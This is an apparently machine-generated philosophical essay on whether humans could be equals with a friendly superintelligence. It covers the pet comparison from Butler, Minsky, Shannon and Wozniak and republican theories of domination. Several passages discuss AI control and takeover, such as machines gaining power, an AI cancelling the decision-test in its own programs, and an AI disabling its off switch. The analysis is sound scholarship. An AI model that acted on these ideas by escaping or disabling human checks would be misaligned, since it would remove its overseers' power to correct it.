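# Can humans be equals with a far more capable AI? Power asymmetry and the comparison with pets

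## The question and where the comparison with pets comes from

Since the nineteenth century, writers on intelligent machines have compared humanity's future with the life of a domestic animal. The comparison is one answer to the question of whether people could live as equals with an AI far more capable than any person, or would have to live under its power. Some writers hope for a partnership. Others think that, even in the best case, the gap in capability would leave people like well-kept dogs, safe and fed but without the power to object.

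The AI in question is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, including science, persuasion, military planning and the design of further AI. A program that outperforms people only at chess does not qualify.

The dispute usually assumes that the AI's builders have succeeded in making it friendly, meaning that it is well disposed to people and takes account of their interests. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, distinguishes friendly AI from aligned AI, which has only goals that fit appropriately with human goals. A friendly AI wishes people well in general but may have some goals that they do not share. In this sense, a man who loves his dog is friendly to it even if he moves to a small city flat for his job.

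Luck, a philosopher, uses an analogy with flying to explain why the friendly case deserves so much attention when a hostile one would be worse. People board planes although a crash would kill everyone, because the best case is a safe arrival and the odds are good. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, passengers could refuse to board without asking about the odds of a crash. Similarly, if the best outcome on offer is life as an AI's pet and that life is bad, people can argue against building a superintelligence without estimating the risk of extinction. If that life is good, the risk of extinction still matters to the decision.

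Luck adds the condition that the alternatives to boarding are no worse, which is hard to meet. For example, staying in the departure lounge is not safe for a person with a fatal illness that a superintelligence might cure. The argument also rests on a borrowed premise, that nothing better than a pet's life is available, which people who hope for partnership deny.

### Capability and power

Capability is what an agent can work out and do, while power is what it can impose on others. Greater capability often doesn't bring greater power. A surgeon knows far more medicine than her patient but may not operate without his consent, and a border official of ordinary ability can refuse entry to a Nobel laureate. A power asymmetry exists when one party can impose its will on another that can neither prevent it nor do the same in return.

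The comparison with pets is mainly about power. A dog's owner holds the lead, buys the food and decides when to call the vet. Whatever is wrong with the dog's position comes from this control, not from the owner's greater intelligence. A much cleverer being with no control over the dog would only be a curiosity to it.

Still, capability can turn into power, and most writers on superintelligence expect that it would. Superintelligent machines might take power by force or cunning. Luck quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that if such machines were trying to kill people, they would certainly succeed. People might also hand over power gradually, without being outwitted, because the machines do the work better. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a report for *Life* magazine, gave an early account of this. The AI specialists he interviewed expected planners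 to give computers nearly complete control of the national economy, because economies were growing too complex for people. They also expected defence departments to hand over military planning for the sake of speed, and diplomats to come to rely on machine simulations of foreign governments.

So limiting a superintelligence's power might be enough for humans to be its equals, without making it less intelligent. That depends on whether people can keep limiting the power of something that plans better than they do.

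### The comparison from Butler to Wozniak

The English writer Samuel Butler made the oldest well-known version of the comparison while living in New Zealand. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published on 13 June 1863 over the signature "Cellarius", treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed the vegetable and animal kingdoms. He suggested that human use did for machines what natural selection did for animals. His example was the watch, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He predicted that machines would in time hold supremacy over the earth, and that people would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man".

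A collection of Butler's early essays prints a longer text of *Darwin Among the Machines*, his letter to The Press, with a passage that the newspaper left out when it reprinted the letter in 1935. In that passage, Butler says that people are creating their own successors by giving machines a power of self-regulation, which will do for machines what intellect has done for humanity. He predicts that people will become inferior to the machines in self-control as well as in power. The machines will feel no jealousy or greed, he says, and patient human slaves will attend to their wants.

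For much of the letter, Butler presents this as good news. People would go on living and even improve, and they would "probably" be better off than in their wild state (the 1935 reprint has "constantly"). He gives two reasons to expect the machines to treat people kindly. Owners treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep well on the whole, because experience teaches them what is best for the animals. The machines would also need people to build new machines, fuel them and repair them. If humanity died out, he thinks the machines would fare at least as badly as the British would if every animal in the country died and no ship could land.

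Butler's argument depends mostly on machines needing people, and he could already see that need coming to an end. In 1863, machines were already helping to make other machines. He allowed that they might one day reproduce without help, because people would want them to and would work towards it. From then on, human safety would depend on the machines' good will alone. The letter closes by calling for war to the death, in which people should destroy every machine. If that is no longer possible, Butler adds, then human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. The same letter claims that eating meat has added to the happiness of the animals eaten, which does not sound serious. He returned to these ideas at greater length in his novel *Erewhon*.

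Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the version that most later writers quote. He was talking to Darrach, who was writing about Shaky, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach had watched Shaky look for a block on a platform, push a ramp into place, roll up it and nudge the block off. Minsky predicted that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach checked this forecast with Minsky's colleagues, and many of them thought fifteen years more likely.

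The remark about pets comes from a discussion of control. Darrach wanted to know what would guarantee that machines making vital decisions would consider human interests. Programmers could have a computer test each important decision for its value to people, but a computer that writes its own programs could also write one that cancelled the test, even without malice. Asked why people couldn't just unplug it, Minsky replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off its food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind and would have America at their mercy if it switched its systems off. Once computers had control, he said, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

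In that setting, the line is plainly a warning about what follows if people hand over control before they know how to keep it. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that researchers had to solve the problem of control before anyone put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. Minsky also said that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, which was paying for most AI research.

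Minsky's exact words are uncertain. They rest on Darrach's article in *Life*, which mistakenly gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. It remains unsettled whether Minsky accepted the quotation as accurate. In a passage about 1967, *American Heritage* (2001) has Minsky predicting that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", whereas in the *Life* version being kept as pets is the lucky outcome. *American Heritage* quotes the line as an example of cockiness about the pace of progress, so Minsky may have used the joke for more than one purpose.

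Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, drew the comparison much more cheerfully. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, an interview that *Omni* magazine ran in a slightly different form, Liversidge (1987) asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Liversidge also asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him. Shannon said it didn't, and that he had always rooted for the machines.

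Later readers have disagreed about what this means. The headline of TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* calls the dog remark a warning about superintelligent AI, but the article itself treats it as a picture of companionship and mutual love. The question about friendship supports the article's reading more than the headline's, though Shannon mentioned neither love nor danger.

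Shannon came closer to the question of power in November 1989, when Horgan, in *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, asked whether he worried that machines would take over some human functions. Shannon found it plausible that machines would be "beyond humans" in a few decades, but he was not worried, because he thought they would not take over so long as people built them. He did not explain why builders would keep control of something more capable than themselves. His condition also leaves out the case that troubled Butler and Minsky, in which machines build the next machines.

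Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, welcomed the prospect outright. In 2015 he said, in a line that Luck quotes, that people want "to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Butler had praised the stable but then worried about servitude.

These four men mostly agree about how people treat dogs, but they focus on different aspects of a dog's life. Wozniak focuses on the care a dog receives, and Minsky on the dog's inability to do anything if that care stopped. Both can be right, since a pet may be comfortable and still wholly in its owner's power. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher whom Luck answers, argues that an AI's power over people would make them unfree, however kindly the AI used it.

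The four statements are weak evidence about the future. Butler gives reasons to expect kindness, but his letter is at least half satire. Minsky's line sums up a serious argument about losing control, but it doesn't explain why machines in control would want pets. Shannon was answering an interviewer's question, and Wozniak was expressing a wish. These men made the comparison familiar but left others to test it.

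### How far the AI of 2026 is from the case

No AI system is a superintelligence as of October 2026. Minsky's 1970 list gives a rough sense of how far away they are. Today's systems can discuss Shakespeare and tell a joke, but they wouldn't be much use for greasing a car. The strongest of them outdo most specialists on written problems in mathematics and programming, and they can work at a computer for hours from a single instruction. Even in software and research, where they are strongest, people still set the priorities and often have to step in when the work goes wrong. The gap has been shrinking fast, so a list of things that AI cannot do goes out of date within a year or so.

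The difference from pets is plainer when it comes to power. Developers can still pause a model's training or withdraw it from use, and some did pause training in 2026. A dog can't do anything like that to its owner. AI therefore doesn't yet have the power that the comparison describes, and people still have choices about whether it ever will. But Minsky's answer about unplugging is a reason not to rely too much on the off switch. Darrach observed in 1970 that power grids, airlines and telephone networks would risk breaking down if someone disconnected their computers. An AI becomes harder to switch off as more services depend on it, and this can happen even if it becomes no more capable.

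Whether people could be equals with such an AI depends first on what "equals" means, since two parties can differ enormously in skill and still have the same standing. The next question is whether a friendly superintelligence would dominate people merely by being able to interfere with them. If it would, bargaining or trade might still protect people, as long as they had something the AI needed, as Butler's machine-minders did. The comparison with pets then needs to be checked against what has happened to dogs, horses and other animals living under human control. Unlike those animals, people would understand their position and could plan around it, so their incentives to please the AI need separate discussion. Proposals for avoiding the pet's position come last, because their value depends on which of these dangers turn out to be real.

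## Deciding what a relationship of equals requires

The word "equals" covers at least four relationships, and none of these four requires equal ability. People might have some of them with a superintelligence but not others.

Two parties have equal moral status if their interests count equally in their own right. A rescue is a good test of whether people see two parties this way. Most people would carry a baby out of a burning house before a dog, and few would blame them. But most would blame a firefighter who chose between two strangers by their exam results, because they don't think a cleverer person's interests count for more.

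Neither of two parties dominates the other if neither can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes. To test for this, the philosopher Philip Pettit asks in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) whether they could look each other in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving either of them good reason for fear or deference.

Fair exchange concerns what each party gives and gets, and a reasonable test of it is whether each could refuse the deal and still be tolerably well off. A farmer selling water to a neighbour who has her own well has to ask a decent price, but if her well has run dry, he can ask for her land. David Hume doubted that justice applied to creatures too weak to resist, so on his view the weak might have no claim to fair terms.

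Equal regard concerns respect, courtesy and other people's readiness to help. Two parties have it if neither gets less of these without good reason. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny (2025) imagines a society that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, although the punishments deter attackers equally well. Black people there are as well protected as anyone else, but they can object that the law ranks them lower.

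A friendly superintelligence could weigh people's interests as heavily as its own and treat them with perfect courtesy, even if they could not stop it from doing anything. Much of the dispute about pets concerns this combination of good treatment and powerlessness, so domination needs the closest look.

### Domination and the eyeball test

Pettit takes the idea from ancient Rome, where writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave. A slave with an easygoing master might do as he pleased all day. The Romans still counted him unfree, because he did so only as long as his master allowed it.

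Pettit defines domination in terms of interference. An agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, by changing it (usually by attaching a penalty), by misrepresenting it, or by credibly threatening to do one of these things. Deception and manipulation therefore count as interference, which matters with an AI that could out-argue anyone. An agent dominates a person in a choice if it has the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets the worker say anything at election time. The employer still dominates the worker, who can speak freely only with the employer's permission.

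Isaiah Berlin described freedom as a matter of which doors are open to a person. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at his discretion. Even while every door stays open, the doorkeeper has "standby control" over where she goes. Pettit also uses Berlin's argument that if freedom meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Philosophers call such a want an adaptive preference, because the person forms it by adjusting to limited options. By this reasoning, the people in Wozniak's remark who want to be the family pet might get their wish and be content, but they would not be free.

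Republicans, as philosophers call those who hold this view of freedom, have traditionally described a dominating power as "arbitrary". Pettit means only that nothing checks the power, though in ordinary English the word suggests caprice or spite. A wise and kindly king whom no court can overrule holds arbitrary power, even if he has excellent reasons for every decree, and he holds much more of it than a spiteful magistrate whose rulings all go to appeal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit now prefers the term "uncontrolled power", which is harder to misread. Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would still be a master starts from this definition.

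Republican theorists disagree about what counts as a check on power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frank Lovett's earlier view that power is no longer domination once public, reliably enforced rules bind it, even if the weaker side had no part in making them. In his example, a ruling group agrees to write down its privileges and have independent judges enforce them, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett accepted that even apartheid might cease to be domination if it kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still be oppressive. Pettit thinks the people under a power must also share in controlling it. A superintelligence bound by an enforceable code that people had no part in writing would therefore do much better by Lovett's standard than by Pettit's.

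Neither philosopher gives self-restraint much weight. Pettit requires outside checks, with an exception only for an inner obstacle that disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A man with a paralysing horror of knives, for example, has no real power to stab anyone. A superintelligence that was incapable of coercing people might therefore meet Pettit's standard, but one that merely preferred not to would fail it. It is hard to say which of these a careful developer would have built.

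Everyone can interfere with everyone else in petty ways, such as by taking the last seat in a café. Pettit therefore treats interference as a serious complaint only when it affects basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. His list includes managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house, acquiring resources and entering contracts. A free person has the same protection in these choices as others, and enough of it to pass the eyeball test.

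The test is whether a person has reason to be afraid, which may not match how they feel. A timid woman may fear a neighbour who has no power over her, and a defiant slave may not fear his master. Passing the test doesn't require perfect protection. Social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may be enough to keep a rich neighbour from bullying others.

Kolodny objects that republicans worry about mere possibilities. In reply, Pettit distinguishes an agent that can interfere now from one that might gain the power to do so later. If an agent might gain that power later, people should worry in proportion to how likely that is. If it already has the power, they can also object to being at its mercy, however unlikely it is to interfere. The AI systems of 2026 mostly raise the worry about future power, because their developers can still pause or withdraw them. If a superintelligence were already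 in control, knowing that it was very unlikely to turn hostile would reassure people about their safety but would not make them free.

Kolodny also argues that domination would be everywhere on this view, since any crowd could gang up on anyone. Pettit answers that a crowd dominates only if its members know that the others would back them. Hostile racists in a café, for example, dominate a newcomer if each knows that the rest would support him in ordering her out. Many copies of one AI system might easily meet this condition, because each could predict what the others would do.

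Equal strength doesn't guarantee freedom from domination either. Andreas Schmidt gives the example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of two perfectly matched gunslingers in a place with no law. Each could kill the other at will, so Schmidt says that each dominates the other. Some philosophers reply that the complaint about domination has always been about unequal status, and the gunslingers have equal status. Whether or not this counts as domination, people and an AI that could destroy each other would both have good reason for fear.

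### Subordination and relational equality

Elizabeth Anderson's essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) turned philosophers' attention to relationships. Many egalitarians had focused on compensating people for bad luck. Anderson argued that they should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members stand in relations of equality, a view now called relational equality. People in such a community can differ in talent and income, provided that nobody has to grovel for what they need. According to a 2024 review of Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, it is still difficult after a quarter of a century to specify what this sort of equality is.

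Pettit sees a close connection between Anderson's view and his own, since people who are secure against one another's interference can deal with one another as equals. Kolodny thinks this misidentifies people's objection, which is to standing below someone else in a social hierarchy. He calls this subordination or inferiority. A person can be subordinate because someone else has power or authority over her, has more power than she does over other people, or gets more regard than she does without having earned it.

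Kolodny's account covers some wrongs that Pettit's does not. In an example Kolodny takes from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, a taxi driver drives past a person of colour and picks up a white person standing behind them. The driver has no power to interfere with what either of them chooses, so there is no domination in Pettit's sense. But white people in that city still have more power than Black people, because white people can get a ride.

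In other respects, subordination is harder to establish. As Pettit explains the theory, a gap in power becomes subordination only if the stronger party uses the power or welcomes having it, or if the weaker party submits to it by feeling fear or gratitude. Even then, the relation is not seriously objectionable if it is tempered, for example by being brief, easy to escape, or confined to one part of life.

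Pettit thinks this makes subordination too easy to end. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. According to Pettit, a Torvald who was full of goodwill and regretted his legal power would no longer subordinate her, but he would still dominate her until the law changed. Pettit also finds it surprising that, on Kolodny's theory, Nora might have a duty to rescue herself by becoming indifferent or defiant.

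Pettit seems to reach this conclusion too quickly. By his own account of the theory, submission is enough for subordination, and it includes gratitude for power that the stronger party doesn't use. If Nora thanks Torvald every day for his restraint, she remains subordinate however much he regrets his position. The same problem would arise with a friendly superintelligence, which might refuse to lord it over people but would probably still have their gratitude.

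Kolodny and Pettit disagree more deeply about whether domination is a separate wrong. Kolodny regards it as an unstable mixture of two concerns, a wish to be safe from invasion and a dislike of social hierarchy. If he is right, people would have nothing to object to under a power that kept them entirely safe and claimed no rank over them. Pettit would say that they still had a master. History has few clear examples of such a power, because powerful people usually claim rank and can never guarantee anyone's safety. A friendly superintelligence would come much closer, so it is a useful case for testing the two theories.

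### Whether an AI could be a master or a superior

In Pettit's view, any agent can dominate others, including a company or a state. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He is writing about people and organisations, but a superintelligence would easily fit the description. An agent must also know of its power in order to dominate, and a superintelligence would hardly overlook it. The people under its power need not know, so they could be unfree for years and learn of it only afterwards.

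Simpler software is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes workers in warehouses and delivery firms whose workload, hours and jobs depend on an algorithm whose decisions they usually can't contest. If the algorithm has no will of its own, it can't be a master, so a republican would look for domination by the company that runs it. Some philosophers say instead that the system itself dominates the workers. This dispute would matter much less with a superintelligence that pursued its own goals.

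Subordination works differently, because Kolodny confines it to human beings. In his 2025 replies to critics, he holds that only natural individuals can stand above or below one another, and in his book he calls it a kind of category mistake to rank a person beneath a collective body such as the state. He is writing about corporations and states in these passages and doesn't discuss AI. But if the restriction applies to AI, a superintelligence could not be anyone's social superior. Even if it ran every court and power station and dominated people thoroughly, they would have no grounds to complain that it ranked above them.

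There is some reason to doubt that the restriction applies to AI. A state is a poor candidate for a social superior because people don't meet it the way they meet each other. An AI that talks to a person every day, remembers her birthday and has opinions about her work is much more like a person. Kolodny traces the human dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, and an AI with a strong personality could well provoke the same reaction. People who felt they ranked below it would not obviously be mistaken.

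People may also control the AI. Kolodny argues that the state is ultimately other people, so citizens can object to standing beneath the officials who make its decisions. People could likewise object to standing beneath the executives or politicians who directed a superintelligence. This objection would not apply if the AI took orders from no one, so Kolodny's theory has the odd result that people might have less to complain about under an AI that had escaped human control. As Pettit notes, Kolodny does allow that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but he treats it as a less obvious wrong than inferiority.

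### Moral status and superhuman ability

People might not have the same moral status as a superintelligence even if it had no power over them. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers an AI that resembles humans in every morally relevant respect but vastly exceeds them in at least one. It might be able to feel a trillion times more pleasure than any human, or achieve things that people could understand no better than a sea turtle understands cryptocurrency.

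Schwitzgebel leaves open whether moral status keeps rising with such capacities. If it does, people should perhaps save the AI first in an emergency, as they would save a baby before a dog. If moral status has a ceiling that humans have already reached, the AI would be just another peer.

Ordinary moral practice supports the ceiling. Geniuses don't get extra votes, and as Schwitzgebel observes, most philosophers think that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities deserve no less moral regard than other adults. This is good evidence but not proof. Some philosophers explain an infant's status by its potential for higher thought, so on their view ability still matters. Someone who rejects the ceiling could also say that the differences among humans are too small to matter compared with a trillionfold one. But they would still have to explain why even large differences among humans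 seem to make no difference to moral status.

A superintelligence might have no moral status at all. People could then be its moral superiors while remaining completely in its power. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI with no conscious experience falls far short of being a person, and he doubts that theorists will soon agree about which systems are conscious.

Some philosophers who work on aligning AI with human values think that theories of equality were never designed for relationships between humans and AI. People differ in how vulnerable they are and how well they can reason about morality, but only within a shared range. An AI may differ in kind, with no wellbeing to protect. These philosophers also say that people help to write the moral rules they live by, whereas an AI system, like a trained dog, only obeys them. That comparison suits limited systems better than a superintelligence,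 which could argue about rules more skilfully than any person. Under a superintelligence, people might be in the dog's position, following rules that they had no part in making and could not fully understand.

Even counting the parties could be difficult. "One person, one vote" works for humans because they can't split or merge, but Schwitzgebel imagines a being that splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday. If every copy has a vote, the being can win elections by copying itself. If the copies share one vote, those that would rather go on living separately get almost no say.

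### Unequal pairs and what restrains the stronger side

Many human relationships combine a large gap in ability or power with some form of equality. The table gives rough judgements of five pairs as they typically are in a country with working courts. Most of these judgements would be less favourable where the law is weak.

| Pair | Equal moral status | Freedom from domination | Fair exchange | Equal regard | What restrains the stronger side |
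|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and employee | Yes | Partial, and weak where the employer can fire at will | Yes, if the worker could find a similar job | Varies with the workplace | Employment law, unions, rival employers |
| Doctor and patient | Yes | Mostly, where treatment requires consent | Yes, if the patient can get care elsewhere | Yes, if the doctor listens | Courts, licensing bodies, second opinions |
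| Parent and child | Yes | Partial, since parents decide a great deal | Does not apply, since care is not a trade | Equal concern without equal authority | Child-protection law, schools, relatives |
| Carer and adult with a severe cognitive disability | Yes, on most philosophers' view | Partial, and dependent on outside supervision | Does not apply to the person receiving care | Owed, but often missing | Courts, inspectors, family |
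| Owner and dog | No, on the usual view | No | No, since the dog cannot refuse | Affection more than respect | Cruelty laws that other people enforce |

A patient can refuse an operation, and so may be freer than a worker whose boss can fire him at will, even though the knowledge gap between doctor and patient is usually far greater. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett's earlier work made the difficulty of leaving part of the explanation, because a worker who can easily get an equally good job depends much less on his current one. Anderson's book *Private Government* (2017) discusses how little say many workers have over their bosses.

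The sharpest objection to Pettit's theory concerns carers. Feminist critics, including Marilyn Friedman, complain that the theory makes loving care look sinister, since even a devoted carer who would never hurt anyone could throw the person in her care down the stairs. Pettit has accepted part of this, and says that in a state of nature, with no law, even caring parents would dominate their children. The usual defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to consider only what someone could do without risking punishment. Where the law forbids abuse, a carer who is physically able to abuse someone would risk punishment for doing so.

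That defence is convincing for human carers, and it also shows that the weaker party doesn't have to be the one who restrains the stronger. An inspector protects an adult with a severe cognitive disability even if that adult never knows the inspector exists. But the defence depends on someone outside the relationship who is strong enough to punish the carer. If nobody could punish a superintelligence, the defence would not work for it, however kind it was.

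Protection from cruelty isn't enough to make a dog its owner's equal. Schwitzgebel notes that in California, torturing or killing a dog can bring up to three years in prison, and leaving one in a vehicle so that it suffers great bodily injury can bring six months. But the owner may still decide where the dog lives, whether it breeds and who gets it next. Some animal rights theorists want to give pets a political standing that would limit these powers. Rules that only forbade a superintelligence from hurting people could leave it with the same wide control over their lives.

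A citizen's relationship with the state is the closest human precedent, because no individual can match a state's power and there is usually no higher authority. Pettit argues that a state need not dominate its citizens if they hold it in check together. They have to stop it from confining them, singling out particular people, and imposing whatever general laws it likes, through means such as constitutions, independent courts and elections. He also relies on contestation, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it stopped or changed.

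He sets a "tough-luck test" for whether this control is good enough. If the system works and the government decides to build a prison next to someone's house, she has good reason to think she was unlucky and that the decision didn't depend on anyone's ill will. This is also a sensible standard for people living under a superintelligence, since some of them would lose out under any decision.

Kolodny replies that a people strong enough to control the state could itself dominate any single citizen. Pettit answers that the people can act together only on plans the constitution already gives them, such as voting. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to organise an attack on cyclists. Pettit's answer is plausible, but he presents his account as a sketch to show that popular control is coherent and doesn't try to show that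 it is feasible.

People have a better chance of controlling a state than they would of controlling a superintelligence. A government needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can constrain it if enough of them refuse to cooperate. An AI that ran its own machines could do without them. Another AI might be strong enough to restrain it, but people would then need a way to restrain that AI.

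## Testing whether a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

A friendly superintelligence could have more power over people than any government has, even if it had no wish to hurt them. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that it would still enslave them. He criticizes research on the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence stays sympathetic to humanity. He also describes the problem as "how do we ensure that AI does not eat us". He thinks that people would survive if this problem were solved, but that they still wouldn't be free.

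Sparrow doesn't predict that superintelligence will arrive. He says he struggles to form an opinion about that. In a footnote, he points out that nobody worries about genetically modified, superintelligent tapirs, which look no less possible. His argument is about what would follow if a superintelligence did arrive, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it liked.
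2. People could not overthrow it or check it in any other way.
3. It would therefore dominate them, however kindly it behaved.
4. They would therefore be unfree.
5. Since people should want to be free, they have strong reason not to build it.

Steps 1 and 2 are predictions about a machine. Steps 3 and 4 apply Pettit's theory of freedom to that machine, and step 5 is a judgement about what freedom is worth.

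### What it would take to check a superintelligence

Sparrow spends little time on the AI's power to interfere. He calls it "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence that such a machine could outwit any attempt to limit its power, and he argues from their assumption. *Trust and Cooperation* gives a reason to question that assumption. It traces the danger to "super-power" rather than superintelligence, since an AI far less clever than a person could still be catastrophic if someone put it in charge of nuclear weapons. It adds that people who expect an explosion of machine intelligence give less attention to the limits on resources and prediction that might slow it.

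If that is right, a superintelligence that controlled nothing important would not be much of a master. But Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so a machine that only answered questions could still interfere with anyone who relied on its answers. Domination can also be partial, because Pettit's definition, as Sparrow quotes it, concerns power over "certain choices". An AI that ran only the railways would dominate people only in their choices about travel. Sparrow's first step is therefore easiest to defend for an AI that already controls a great deal.

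The second step depends on what counts as a check. Sparrow says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". He means that a government must listen to its citizens and justify its actions in terms they accept, and that it must lose its power if it fails to convince them. The final guarantee of this loss of power is the citizens' ability to overthrow the government. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses Pettit's word "antipower" for the power that free people hold over whoever governs them. People would have no antipower over a superintelligence that nobody could overthrow, even if it listened to every complaint.

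*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by starting from public bodies that voters do not directly control, such as central banks. To the extent that these bodies avoid dominating people, it is because the people they answer to can still monitor, challenge and override them. When an institution dominates people, the usual republican remedy is to reform it, perhaps by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. But if the domination comes from the gap in capability, reforming the institution won't remove it. The paper adds that Pettit never designed his theory to explain how people could contest the decisions of an agent that radically outperforms them.

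This argument moves a little too quickly from capability to power, since a patient can stop a surgeon without knowing any medicine. To override a superintelligence, people would need control over something it depends on, and it must not be able to take that control away. Whether they could keep that control depends on engineering and politics. A friendly AI might leave them an off switch, but if it could disable the switch whenever it wanted, they would have it only with the AI's permission, and a republican would not count that as a check.

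### Four escapes for a friendly AI

Sparrow considers four ways in which an AI might have all this power without being a master. The simplest is that it would interfere only when this was in people's interests. Pettit's early account seems to invite this suggestion, because it calls power arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those it affects. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because his subjects couldn't resist him if he stopped doing good. Pettit's account also refers to people's interests as they themselves judge them. An AI that stopped a man from taking up mountaineering because it correctly foresaw a fall would be acting on its own judgement of his interests rather than his.

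The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow takes this idea from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and compares such an AI to an executive that serves a legislature. He sees some merit in the comparison, since people can clearly use AI as a tool for their own ends. But officials carry out a legislature's decisions partly because it can remove them if they don't. A superintelligence would follow instructions only as long as it chose to, and people could do nothing if it stopped.

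Some researchers hope for a stronger guarantee, that the AI would never want to harm people. Sparrow argues that this would require a machine that wants to serve human interests from the start and never wants to change its motives, because nobody could restrain it later. He admits that this possibility pushes republican intuitions about liberty "to their limits", but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the machine could eat them if it wanted to.

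This is the hardest of Sparrow's rejections to accept. Republicans want protection that would survive a change of heart in the powerful party, because masters do change their minds. If this machine were certain never to change its mind, that danger would never arise. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) states the rule Sparrow needs, which is that a person must be safe whatever the powerful party might come to prefer. The rule clearly covers unlikely changes of preference, but it is much less clear about impossible ones, and an AI that is certain never to want to harm people is hard to tell apart from one that cannot want to.

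Sparrow concedes that people would be free if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. This fits Pettit's exception for inner obstacles that disable an agent, such as a paralysing horror of knives. But Sparrow doubts anyone could design such an AI. He wonders whether something with such limits on its desires would be an agent, and so whether it would be genuinely intelligent. Luck answers that a decent person is incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes her less of an agent. He allows that ruling out a much larger set of desires might be different.

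Even if this doubt is justified, it doesn't help Sparrow's case. In Pettit's theory only agents can dominate, so a machine that wasn't an agent could not be a master, however capable it was. People would have to worry instead about whoever directed it.

His other doubts are more serious. He thinks people probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence, even if the limits are possible in principle. He also thinks fixed motives would create another danger, because the machine's idea of human interests might differ from people's real interests. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI built to make paperclips, which uses people as raw material because it doesn't realise that this defeats the purpose of the request. An AI might need to revise its motives to correct a misunderstanding about what people need, but if it can revise them, it might turn against people. Sparrow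 sees in this a "profound tension" between the AI's freedom and human freedom.

Sparrow offers the eyeball test as further evidence. AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, he says, and staring into its security cameras is unlikely to reassure anyone that it regards them as an equal. He takes the test to show whether people feel dominated and, provided they generally understand their relationships, whether they really are dominated. Lovett and Pettit apply it only once it is clear that one party has the power to interfere, to check whether the other has enough protection. They compare it to checking whether a child's spots have gone, which shows whether a child who had measles has recovered, but not whether the child had measles in the first place. On their reading, people's unease in front of the cameras would not be separate evidence of domination, because they might simply feel awe, as a beginner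 at chess may feel in front of a grandmaster.

### Luck's parallel with God

Luck agrees that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but argues that the objection to such a being would also apply to God. If people should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, then they should not want God to exist either.

He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's description of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and sets aside the God of particular scriptures, who has a part in the deaths of Job's children. Swinburne's God must also be perfectly good, because an all-knowing being knows which action is best, and a perfectly free one, with no irrational influences on it, always does what it believes is best. Luck's argument also works for any less perfect being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly superintelligence,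 including one that could intervene in the world but never does.

Luck then applies Sparrow's points to God. God's goodness doesn't prevent domination, because people have no control over what God does to them. God might consult them before flooding the world, but they could not depose God if they disliked the decision. They could hardly look God in the eye as equals either. Luck calls anyone who wants God to exist a pro-theist, whether or not they believe in God. A pro-theist has to reject at least one of Sparrow's premises.

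The argument doesn't persuade people who don't want God to exist. Some atheists accept this conclusion and are glad to think that no such ruler exists. Another of Luck's examples may do more to persuade them. He imagines an alien civilisation so advanced that it could interfere in human life, but so wise and kind that it would do so only when this was right. He finds it suspect, and rather self-centred, to wish that no such civilisation existed.

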